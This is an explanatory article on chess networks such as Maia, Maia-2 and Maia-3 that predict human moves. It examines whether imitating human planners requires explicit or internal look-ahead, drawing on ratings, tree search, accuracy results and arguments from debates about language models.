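# Chess models trained to predict human moves and what they show about imitating planners

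## Chess ratings, move predictors and tree search

A human-move predictor is a chess program that predicts the move a person would play in a given position, even when that move is a mistake. Most chess programs, usually called engines, instead look for the move most likely to win, and the strongest have played better than any human for about twenty years. Researchers build human-move predictors as sparring partners and teaching aids, and to study how people make decisions.

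Models that predict human chess moves raise the more general question of whether imitating a planner requires planning. A player considering a capture will usually think through the opponent's reply and what might follow, but the game record shows only the moves. A neural network trained on such records can still learn to predict many of the moves, and it is not obvious whether it has to do some planning to predict them. Chess makes this question measurable because players have numerical ratings, billions of games are on record, and experimenters can switch a search through future moves on or off.

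### Ratings, Lichess and time controls

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results. In the system of the physicist Arpad Elo, only the difference between two ratings matters. A player who leads by d points has the expected score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect ½. For a lead of 200 points, the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) work the formula through: 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. That is 76% of the points, which need not mean 76% wins; 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games come to the same. After each game the rating moves by a constant K times the gap between the actual and the expected score. With K = 10, our favourite gains 2.4 points for winning and drops 7.6 for losing.

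Researchers also use the relation backwards. They let a program play opponents of known rating and read its strength off the score. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did this with the table of the World Chess Federation (FIDE), in which a 75% score puts a player 193 points above the average opponent. (The formula above gives 191. The small difference comes from the curve behind the table.)

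*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) compared the formula's predictions with the results of about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or more. The player with the white pieces, who moves first, scored about 0.04 points a game more than predicted, an advantage equivalent to about 35 rating points. Players facing much stronger opponents also did a little better than predicted. These errors are modest. For scale, a 30-point gap between two programs is about as large as the advantage of playing White.

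Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lichess warns against comparing its ratings with those of other organisations, because the players and the methods differ. A 2000 on Lichess is therefore not equivalent to a 2000 from FIDE. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system that attaches an uncertainty to every rating. New players start at 1500 ± 1000, and the interval narrows as they play more games.

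Most human-move predictors use data from Lichess, a free, open-source chess site. Its users play more than five million games a day, and it publishes every rated game in an open database that holds over 7 billion games of standard chess.

The site sorts games by time control, the amount of time players have on their clocks. It adds the initial time in seconds to forty times the increment, which is the number of seconds a player gets back for each move. A "5+3" game, with five minutes and a three-second increment, comes to 300 + 120 = 420 seconds. Games under three minutes by this count are bullet, except those under half a minute, which are UltraBullet. Games from three to just under eight minutes are blitz, those from eight to just under twenty-five are rapid, and longer games are classical. Some older studies use different cutoffs. Players have a separate rating for each format.

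Much of the training data comes from blitz games, and Zhang and colleagues note that people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. A predictor trained on these games imitates people who had little time to calculate, so we may learn less from it about how the same people plan with an hour on the clock.

### Policy, value and two ways of training

The networks in question compute one or both of two things. A policy gives each legal move in a position a probability. A value estimate predicts the result of the game from that position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that does both, the core of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, and write it as

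(**p**, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the position, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, **p** is the list of move probabilities, and v is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Computing f_θ(s) takes one pass through the network.

A human-move predictor learns its policy by imitation. For each position from a human game, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(m), where p(m) is the probability the network gave to the move m that the person played. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average loss.

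Suppose 60% of players of a given rating choose move A in a position, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A network that assigns these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.90, the lowest possible. A network that assigns 0.98 to A and 0.01 to each of the others has an average penalty of 1.85, because it gives very little probability to the moves that 40% of players choose. The penalty does not depend on whether A is a good move, so if most players at this level fall for a trap, the ideal predictor gives the losing move most of the probability.

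Players of different strengths fall for different traps, so many predictors also take the players' ratings as input, which is called rating conditioning. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes rating conditioning in Maia-2, which has eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. An experimenter can keep the board fixed, change the category, and see which move the network ranks first.

Training by self-play has another aim. AlphaZero started from random moves and the rules of the game, with no human games at all. It played against itself, choosing each move by a tree search that the network guided, and after each game training reduced the loss

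l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the value estimate v and the actual result z, and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, like the imitation loss, but its target **π** is the set of move probabilities produced by the search. A search normally finds better moves than the policy alone, so the policy improves by copying it. The improved policy then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. Within 24 hours, this training had produced superhuman chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that all earlier strong chess programs had relied on a different kind of search, alpha-beta, and on chess-specific rules of thumb.

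Training a chess network on human games and training it on self-play can use the same architecture and nearly the same formula, but the target moves come from different sources. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia, the first in this line of predictors, by keeping the general design of AlphaZero's network and replacing the self-play games with human ones. They also trained it to estimate a position's value from the results of those human games. A predictor of this kind therefore has both parts that a tree search requires, a move prediction and a value estimate.

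### Accuracy and temperature

The standard score for a predictor is move-matching accuracy, the share of test positions in which its most probable move is the one the person played. Researchers usually leave out opening moves, which people play from memory, and moves made with less than thirty seconds on the clock, which are erratic. Zhang and colleagues assembled a set of 884,049 blitz positions with these exclusions, and *Chessformer* (2026), the paper that introduced Maia-3, reuses it to make its results comparable with earlier ones.

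No predictor can score 100%. In the example with moves A, B and C, a predictor does best by naming A every time, which is right in 60% of cases. Nobody knows the highest possible score over a whole test set, so it is hard to say whether a predictor at 55% could improve much.

Accuracy also depends only on the network's first choice. A network that gives the human's move 0.45 and some other move 0.50 scores zero on that position. For this reason, *UniMaia* (2026) also reports expected accuracy, the average probability the network assigned to the human's move. But expected accuracy can favor an overconfident predictor. The well-matched predictor in our example, with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gets 0.46, while the overconfident one with 0.98 on A gets 0.59, although its cross-entropy is about twice as bad.

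When a predictor actually plays a game, it needs a way to get from probabilities to one move. It can draw a move at random in proportion to the policy, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy play. Temperature, written T, covers the ground between these and beyond. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

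| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At T = 0.5, for instance, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each by their sum, 0.46. It now plays move C, which one player in ten would choose, only about 2% of the time. If C is a blunder, the program has become stronger without further training. Its move-matching accuracy has not changed, since A is still the most probable move. Playing strength can therefore change while accuracy stays the same, so a rating alone does not measure how well a program imitates.

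### One rollout of tree search

In explicit search, a program around the network tries out sequences of future moves before choosing a move. The most important form for human-move predictors is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaZero used. MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating a four-step procedure called a rollout (some papers say playout or simulation).

In the earlier example, the policy gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After three rollouts, the search has tried A twice, B once and C not at all. For the player to move in the starting position, the positions reached through A had an average value of −0.2, and the one reached through B had a value of +0.1.

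In the selection step, the program picks a move from the top of the tree, favouring moves with a high probability under the policy, a high average value so far, and few visits. A has the highest probability, but its average value is low and it has already had two visits. C is unvisited but has a low probability. The program therefore picks B. The position after B is already in the tree, so the program selects the opponent's reply by the same rule, with the values reversed because the opponent wants the opposite result.

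*Expand.* The reply leads to a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds it.

In the evaluation step, the network runs once on the new position and produces a value estimate and a policy for later rollouts to use there. In this example, the value is +0.5 for the player who moved first.

In the *backup* step, the program carries that value back along the path and updates the records. B now has two visits and an average of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = +0.3.

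The next rollout starts from the top of the tree with the updated figures. After 50 rollouts, A might have 12 visits, B 35 and C 3. The program can then play the most visited move, or choose a move at random in proportion to the visits, here with probability 0.24 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.06 for C. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) uses both the network alone, which plays its most probable move, and a version with 100 rollouts, which plays the most visited one.

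In the example, the network's first choice was A, but the search led the program to play B. Making such changes is the purpose of search in an engine built to win. In a predictor, the change brings the prediction closer to human play if the people it imitates would have looked one move further and seen what was wrong with A, but takes it further away if they would have played A anyway.

Chess programs differ widely in how much they search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, an engine that uses alpha-beta search, searched about 70 million. Searches meant to imitate people can use only a few dozen rollouts per move.

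### Three places where planning can happen

Planning can enter a predicted move at three points, and discussions of imitation easily run them together.

The game record doesn't show whether the player who made a training move worked through several lines before choosing it or played it on sight in two seconds.

Planning can also happen in a search program that calls the network. Anyone can then read the search tree, count the rollouts or turn the search off.

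The last is the network's own single pass. Some layers may represent the opponent's likely reply and the move after it, and later layers may use this to choose the current move. This is internal look-ahead, and researchers have to examine the computation inside the network to find it. A single pass has the same number of layers however difficult the position is, so any planning in it is limited to a fixed amount of computation, whereas a search can run for as long as its user allows.

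AlphaZero searches explicitly in both training and play, and it learned without human games. Maia learned to predict the moves of human players, who plan, but it does so without explicit search. Its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it looks ahead within its single forward pass. It might instead have learned a very large number of regularities, such as "on boards like this, players rated 1500 take the pawn", which reflect the players' planning only through the moves they tend to make.

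The moves in the training data reflect some planning by the human players, although how much is uncertain, especially in blitz. It is unclear whether imitating those moves accurately also requires explicit search around the network, look-ahead within it, or neither. Experimenters can test the need for explicit search fairly directly by comparing the same network's move-matching accuracy with and without search. A network that predicts just as well without search may still be looking ahead internally.

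## Arguments on whether predicting a planner requires planning

Most of the general arguments about predicting planners come from debates about language models. Applied to chess, they lead to different expectations about where a predictor without search should succeed or fail.

### Prediction as a harder task than play

The most demanding view is that a perfect predictor has to compute whatever the planner computed, and sometimes more. The best-known argument for this is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), which discusses GPTs, language models that learn to predict the next word of text from the internet. Yudkowsky argued that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever it predicts. He was replying to people who had reasoned that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

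Yudkowsky argued that producing a text can take far less ability than predicting it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the rest. He did not expect GPTs to be able to do this with large primes.

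Two of Yudkowsky's other arguments apply more directly to chess. The first is that people may spend hours on a text that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per word. Similarly, a chess network gets one pass to predict a move that took its player ten minutes. The second is that a person can blunder without trying to, but a predictor has to work out which blunder the person will make. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and act them out, which doesn't make her equally error-prone.

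*Playing Dumb* studies a chess counterpart to the actress, using positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers identified 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at settings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network had kept much of the relevant information while predicting a weak player's errors. Some of the gain may come from the retraining itself, though, and representing a threat to a piece is not the same as calculating the moves that follow.

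Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a small experimental version of the factoring problem. They took 32 random bits, applied a simple updating rule four times, and trained a model to predict the result from the starting bits with h of them removed. Generating the data takes little computation for any h, but the predictor has to account for 2^h possible starting points, and the computation it needed grew exponentially with h.

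Chess differs from both examples in that nothing on the board is hidden. The predictor is given the same position as the player and lacks only what was in the player's head, such as which lines they considered and where they stopped calculating.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic agreed that human ability sets no ceiling on the task but rejected the reasoning. The critic argued that any real predictor has limited resources and must use them where they most reduce its prediction error. Imitating the process that causes a systematic error is often the most efficient way to predict it, while random errors are rarely worth trying to predict. In chess, a predictor could learn that players at some level overlook backward knight moves, but it would waste capacity trying to predict a slip of the mouse. The critic also objected that "harder than being a human" compares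 things with no common scale, since brains also predict their sensory input. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the narrower claim that being a human is not enough to solve the GPT's task.

Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post argues about the training task but draws a conclusion about what the trained models are. A defender replied that the argument needs only the claim that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. I think both are right. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly distinguishes levels of description, arguing that people are also predictors at one level. In chess, training rewards look-ahead wherever it improves the predictions, but whether a given network has learned to look ahead is a separate question that has to be tested.

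### Why memorization is not enough

A predictor could avoid planning by remembering what people had played in each position, but only for the opening moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games, then drew test positions from 1,000 games played in another month. Only 14.7% of the test positions were also in the training set, and most of those came from very early in the game. A table of the training positions would therefore have had no entry for about 85% of the test positions, and for an even larger share of those in the middlegame.

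Sequences of moves diverge just as quickly. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) looked at moves 15 to 20 in 100,000 games between engines and found as much variety as 98,262 equally likely sequences would give, close to the maximum of 100,000. People may repeat themselves more than engines do, but their games also reach sequences with no precedent. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which predict a move from counts of earlier move sequences, and found the lowest accuracy 50 half-moves into the game, or around move 25. It attributes this to players having more choices in the middlegame. That may be only part of the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that human moves became more predictable to their neural network as the game went on.

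### Amortization

A network that cannot look up the answer has to generalize from similar positions, and the amortization view holds that this can replace search. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 ways to play the next two half-moves, 810,000 ways to play four, and 729 million ways to play six. Human players examine a tiny fraction of these, and the game record keeps only the position and the move they chose. A network trained on enough of these pairs may learn to predict the move directly from the position, much as players learn to spot at a glance a tactic they once had to work out. The laborious thinking still happened, but the people who played the training games did it earlier.

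Search needs only a short program but takes a long time to run, whereas recognition runs quickly but needs a long program. Finzi and colleagues produced this trade-off in a second experiment, using a rule that generates moving, colliding patterns. A model with enough computation can apply the rule step by step, which requires only a short program. Models with too little computation for this seem to have learned the patterns and their collisions instead, which requires a much longer one. When the researchers let a model work through the intermediate steps, it abruptly overtook the others above a certain amount of computation, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. A chess network's method may likewise depend on its depth and on how much computation is used to train it.

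On the amortization view, therefore, a predictor does not need explicit search, though the network may or may not look ahead inside its single pass. Ruoss and colleagues provide some support for this view, although they trained their networks on an engine's judgements rather than on human moves. The networks came close to the engine's play but did not match it. Such networks seem most likely to fail in positions where a small detail makes the usual answer wrong.

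### A mate in two

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and one of the 37 legal moves, queen to g8 with check, forces mate in two. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook must. The knight then mates on f7, since Black's own rook and pawns fill every square around the king and nothing can capture the knight.

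A predictor could find the queen move by calculating three half-moves: the queen's check, Black's only legal reply, and the knight's mate. But this is the smothered mate, one of the best-known patterns in chess. A network trained on enough positions with a cornered king, a knight on h6 and a queen aiming at g8 could give the right move a high probability without considering Black's reply. A correct prediction here is therefore almost no evidence of which method the network used.

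If the black queen is on b7 instead of b2, the corner looks exactly the same, but the queen guards f7 along the seventh rank. After the same moves, it captures the knight, and White has lost a queen and a knight. A network that responds only to the pattern in the corner will still favour the queen sacrifice, while one that follows the line to its end can detect that Black captures the knight.

Some players would still try the sacrifice when it no longer works, so a human-move predictor should still give it some probability. An experimenter therefore needs many such pairs of positions, with data on what people played in each kind, and should check whether the network's probabilities shift as the human choices do. The deciding details should also be rare in the training games, because a network can learn an exception such as "unless the queen guards f7" as part of the pattern. Forced mates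 that begin with a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, would also be a good test. Even a network that passed these tests might be relying on a very large number of learned patterns rather than planning.

### The limit set by noise

Players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and no amount of search will tell a predictor which of them is at the board. Write q(m | s) for the share of players at a given rating who would choose move m in position s. The highest possible move-matching accuracy is then

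A* = the average over positions s of max_m q(m | s).

If 95% of players choose the same move in one position and 40% choose the most popular move in another, the best possible average accuracy over the two positions is 67.5%. Search may help a predictor estimate these percentages, but it cannot change them.

Researchers have estimated the limit on how well some other kinds of human behaviour can be predicted. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a lookup table of people's recorded behaviour in each case to approximate the best achievable prediction, and compares existing theories with it. By this standard, the leading theory of choice under risk was 95% complete, although its raw error looked large, while the best model of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete. Raw error can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model could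 still improve.

*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) warns that nobody can build such a benchmark in many domains, and the chess middlegame looks like one of them. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so most entries in the table would rest on a single move. Popular openings supply thousands of moves per position, but researchers usually exclude those moves.

The limit also depends on what information the predictor receives. *Chessformer* points out that players form plans, so their earlier moves may help predict the next one, and its main models receive the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Information about who is playing could help too. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tuning Maia-2 to individual players raised mean accuracy by only 0.5%, though a different method or more games per player might raise it further.

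Some of the apparent noise in human moves may come from the predictor's failure to calculate. A predictor that cannot tell the b2 and b7 versions of our mate apart will see players sacrifice the queen in some games and not in others, and will treat this as disagreement among them. Looking ahead would let it distinguish the two versions. Finzi and colleagues argue more generally that what counts as random depends on how much computation the observer can do.

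### Stronger players and deeper plans

The need for search may also depend on the player's strength. A beginner who captures any undefended piece is easy to imitate without looking ahead, but a master may reject the same capture because of something five half-moves later. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that search improved predictions more at higher ratings. It suggests that this is because stronger players plan more deeply, so modelling their planning explicitly helps more, and it makes the same suggestion about games with longer time controls.

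Checking whether strong players are harder to predict is a poor test of this view, because strong players probably agree with one another more often, which raises the limit on accuracy. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 model, without search, matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Above 2800, accuracy fell to 58.0%. Deeper planning might explain the drop, but so might a shortage of training games at that level, or the fact that Maia-3 was trained on blitz games and tested here on rapid ones.

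Strong players also recognize more patterns than weak ones. If most of their advantage comes from this, a network could learn it through amortization, and the benefit of search might not grow with rating.

### Predictions

The four views can all be partly true. For each view, the table lists what we would expect if it were the main explanation for the results.

| View | Accuracy | Playing strength | Player rating | Thinking time |
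|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor must compute what the planner computed | Falls short without look-ahead, most of all in tactical positions | An accurate predictor holds at least the ability of the players it predicts | Predicting stronger players takes more computation | Moves that took long calculation are hardest for a single pass |
| Amortization | Rises with data and network size; search adds little | Close to that of the players imitated, with lapses in unusual positions | Strong players require more training, but not explicit search | Matters little if the training games include enough slow play |
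| Noise limit | Levels off well below 100%, with or without search | No direct prediction, since strength can change while accuracy does not | Highest where players agree most | Lower after long thought if the player was torn between several moves |
| Need for search grows with skill | Search helps little on average if most players tested are weak | Without search, falls short of strong players | The gain from search rises with rating | The gain from search rises with time |

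If the network predicts moves less accurately when players thought for a long time, that would fit several of these views, since the players may have disagreed about a hard choice or the network may have failed to reproduce their calculations. Adding search to the same network helps separate these explanations, because search can supply missing calculation but cannot remove real disagreement between players.

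## Predicting human moves without search

The four views differ first on how accurately a model can predict human moves without search. Most of the measurements come from three generations of Maia, which overlapping teams of researchers released in 2020, 2024 and 2026. None of the three models searches before predicting a move.

### Why weakened engines predict people badly

Before Maia, people usually made a beatable computer opponent by limiting how many half-moves a strong engine could look ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether engines weakened this way choose the same moves as people. They built nine test sets from Lichess games played in December 2019, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set drew on 10,000 games between players in that band and held about 500,000 positions, excluding the first ten half-moves of each game and moves made in time trouble.

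Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with depth limits from 1 to 15 half-moves, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest versions were the best predictors of almost every group. Even for players rated 1100, the best predictor was a version they would almost never beat. This suggests that a lower depth limit does not make Stockfish play like a weaker person. If it did, the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best.

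The likely reason is that lowering an engine's depth limit adds mistakes that differ from the ones people make. An engine limited to three half-moves never overlooks a threat to take its queen next move, but it misses everything past the limit. A player rated 1100 can leave the queen where a bishop across the board can take it, yet play out a familiar mating pattern that runs well past three half-moves.

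Engines also decide between moves by tiny margins. In a quiet position, five moves may be almost equally good, and Stockfish may choose one over the others by a few hundredths of a pawn. Small changes in the search can then change its choice. Stockfish versions limited to depths 5 and 15 chose the same move in only 47% of the positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, can also be weakened by using a network from earlier in its training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight such versions. The strongest matched 46% of the moves made by players rated 1900, more than any version of Stockfish tested, but no version matched players at one level much better than players at another. One of the stronger versions, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

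### Nine networks for nine rating bands

For Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine small convolutional networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Such networks process the board much as an image classifier processes a picture. Each network received the current position and the 12 half-moves before it. The researchers took its most probable move as its prediction and left out tree search, which they found made the predictions worse.

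| Network trained on players rated | Most accurate on players rated | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network was most accurate for players rated near its own training band, and its accuracy fell on either side. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network on players rated 1100, reached 46%, which equalled the best result of any engine on any group. Accuracy tends to peak slightly above the training band, perhaps because a network's first choice leaves out mistakes that only a minority of players make, and so resembles the choice of a slightly stronger player.

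The nine networks also often predicted the same move. The 1100 and 1900 networks had the same first choice in 65% of positions, and networks for neighbouring ratings agreed in up to 79%. Much of predicting a human move apparently does not depend on the player's rating.

To test whether Maia's lead over Leela came entirely from obvious moves, such as taking back a piece, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the positions by how much better the best move was than the second best, according to Stockfish. Both programs did better where one move stood out, but Maia's lead was about the same throughout, which suggests that obvious moves don't fully explain it. The test doesn't show how Maia handles positions that require calculation, because a move can stand out and still be hard to find, or be one of several good moves and easy to choose.

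### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted a move as a blunder if, by Stockfish's evaluation, it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia and Leela both predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Maia was more accurate than Leela at nearly every level of move quality, including blunders. An engine that looks for the best move can match a blunder only by making the same mistake.

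Predicting that a player is likely to blunder is easier than predicting which blunder they will make. For the easier task, the researchers trained separate networks on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They tested them on equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. The best network scored 67.7% from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. Stockfish uses search to produce that evaluation, so only the 67.7% was achieved without search.

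Blunders are less common in real games than in this test, so the network's warnings would be less reliable there. If one move in ten were a blunder, and the network were right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. Maia's move-prediction networks did far worse at this task than the specialised ones.

The researchers then had networks predict whether more than 10% of the players who reached a common position had blundered there. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that this task is easier because pooling many decisions removes some of the noise in individual ones. However, these positions came almost entirely from the early and late parts of games, so the pooling may not be the only difference.

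### One network for every rating

The nine Maia networks were trained independently, and their predictions could change erratically from one rating to the next. In one puzzle with a mate in one, the 1100 network found the mate and the 1700 network missed it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. They trained it on 169 million rapid games, with extra weight on games between players of unequal strength.

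Maia-2 first uses a convolutional network to turn the position into eight feature maps, 8×8 grids of learned information about the squares. Attention layers then combine the maps. In an attention layer, each item (here a feature map) produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The better one item's query matches another item's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Maia-2 adjusts the queries according to the ratings:

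Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W.

Here e_a and e_o are embeddings, learned lists of numbers that represent the rating categories of the player to move and the opponent. ⊕ joins the two lists, and W is a learned matrix. The feature maps are the same for every player, but the ratings change how the network combines them. When Tang and colleagues removed this mechanism from a version trained on the original Maia's data, average accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.8%.

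They compared Maia-2 with three of the original networks, on 106,740 positions from rapid games:

| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 15 | Best of three Maia networks | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 36.86% | 51.48% | 51.72% |
| 1600 to 1999 | 39.83% | 52.61% | 54.15% |
| 2000 and above | 44.61% | 53.20% | 53.87% |
| Average of the groups | 40.43% | 52.43% | 53.25% |

Maia-2's average accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points higher than the average from using the best of the three Maia networks for each group, as in the table. Tang and colleagues report an improvement of almost 2 points because they compared Maia-2 with the best single Maia, the 1500 network, which averages 51.39% but is a poor choice for predicting players above 2000. Maia-2 achieved its improvement without seeing any earlier positions, though, which probably reduced its accuracy.

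The gain is clearer in perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A model that always split its probability evenly among four moves, including the one played, would have a perplexity of 4. On a set of positions with Stockfish evaluations, the best original network averaged 4.67 and Maia-2 4.07. This means that the typical probability given to the human's move rose from roughly 21% to 25%. Accuracy doesn't reflect much of this gain because it depends only on the model's top choice.

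#### Coherence across ratings

Tang and colleagues also measured coherence, meaning how smoothly the predictions change with the rating setting. They called a position monotonic if the predicted probability of the best move rose at every step up in rating. About 1% of positions were monotonic for the original Maia networks, compared with 27% for Maia-2. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rose from 0.22 at a setting of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900.

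The 27% figure comes from a strict test. Nine rating levels give eight steps, and a tiny dip at any one of them disqualifies a position. If the steps were independent, 27% would mean that the probability rose at about 85% of them, and 1% would mean about 56%, little better than chance. Tang and colleagues also used a looser test, which a model passes in a given position if its first choice switches from a worse move to the best one at some rating and then stays there. Maia-2 passed in about 22% of positions and the original networks in about 17%.

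Nobody knows what the right percentage would be. People don't always improve smoothly: a beginner may take a pawn without thinking, an intermediate player may decline it out of caution, and an expert may calculate that it is safe to take. Tang and colleagues therefore designed Maia-2 to encourage coherence without forcing it. Smooth predictions are more useful for teaching, but they don't necessarily describe human play more accurately.

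Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's first choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. The network does the same amount of computation at every rating setting, but it can still imitate part of how differences in planning between players rated 1100 and 1900 affect their moves.

### Squares as tokens

Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network that large language models use. A transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers, and its attention layers update each token using information from the others. Maia-3 has one token for each of the 64 squares. A square's token starts with 96 numbers that record which of the 12 kinds of piece (six types in two colors), if any, stood there in the current position and in each of the seven before it. Two rating embeddings of 128 numbers each, one for the player and one for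 the opponent, bring the total to 352.

Attention has no built-in sense of where the tokens are, so the designers have to supply one. In a sentence, the distance between words usually works well enough. On a chessboard, the corners a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be, but a bishop can cross between them in one move if the diagonal is open. Maia-3 handles this with Geometric Attention Bias. For squares i and j in position s, it computes

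score(i, j) = q_i·k_j / √d + B_ij(s),

where q_i is the query of square i, k_j is the key of square j, and d is the length of these lists. B_ij(s) is a bonus or penalty for that pair of squares. To find it, the network compresses the whole board into a short summary, turns the summary into a set of weights, and uses the weights to mix learned 64×64 templates. In an example from *Chessformer*, with a white rook on c1, the bias favours squares a rook's move away and the other term favours important pieces. Together they direct the attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

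With 5 million parameters, this method reached 55.4%, compared with 54.7% for a fixed embedding for each square and 54.6% for a bias that depends only on the distance and direction between squares. The method gives the network a convenient way to represent which squares are connected, which would be useful whether or not the network looks ahead.

Maia-3 doesn't sort ratings into categories. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them in proportion:

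e(r) = (1 − r/5000)·e_weak + (r/5000)·e_strong.

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one. The researchers trained Maia-3 on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampling so that all skill levels had about the same weight. They tested it on blitz positions from Zhang and colleagues, which later papers call the Allie test set after that group's predictor.

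| Predictor | Parameters | Earlier moves or positions in the design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 7 positions | 57.1% |
| Maia-3 | 23 million | 7 positions | 56.6% |
| Maia-3 | 5 million | 7 positions | 55.4% |
| Maia-3 without history | 5 million | None | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | All moves so far | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | None | 52.0% |
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in all | 12 half-moves | 51.6% |

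The largest Maia-3 also scored higher than the much larger Allie, which reached 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, did better than Maia-2 on this set, but it had the advantage of receiving all the earlier moves as input. Maia-2 beat the original Maia by only 0.4 points here, where each player was paired with the nearest of the original's nine networks. This is further evidence that the 2-point improvement came mostly from the choice of comparison.

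All the Maia-3 models in the table have eight layers, but the larger models have wider layers, which use more numbers to represent each square. The 1.7-point gain from the smallest model to the largest therefore came without any increase in the number of sequential steps the network can carry out. That fits amortization more naturally than the idea that the smaller models lacked a longer calculation. It doesn't settle the matter, because a wider network might also follow more lines of play in parallel.

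Model size mattered several times more for predicting strong players than weak ones. For very strong players, Maia-3 improved on the best earlier predictor without search by up to 5 points. This pattern fits two of the four views, since predicting strong players might require more computation or more learned knowledge. The result is some evidence against the claim that a model needs explicit search to predict strong players. However, search might improve Maia-3's predictions of these players, and its results on the Allie set alone cannot rule that out.

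### Separate bands again, and a borrowed engine

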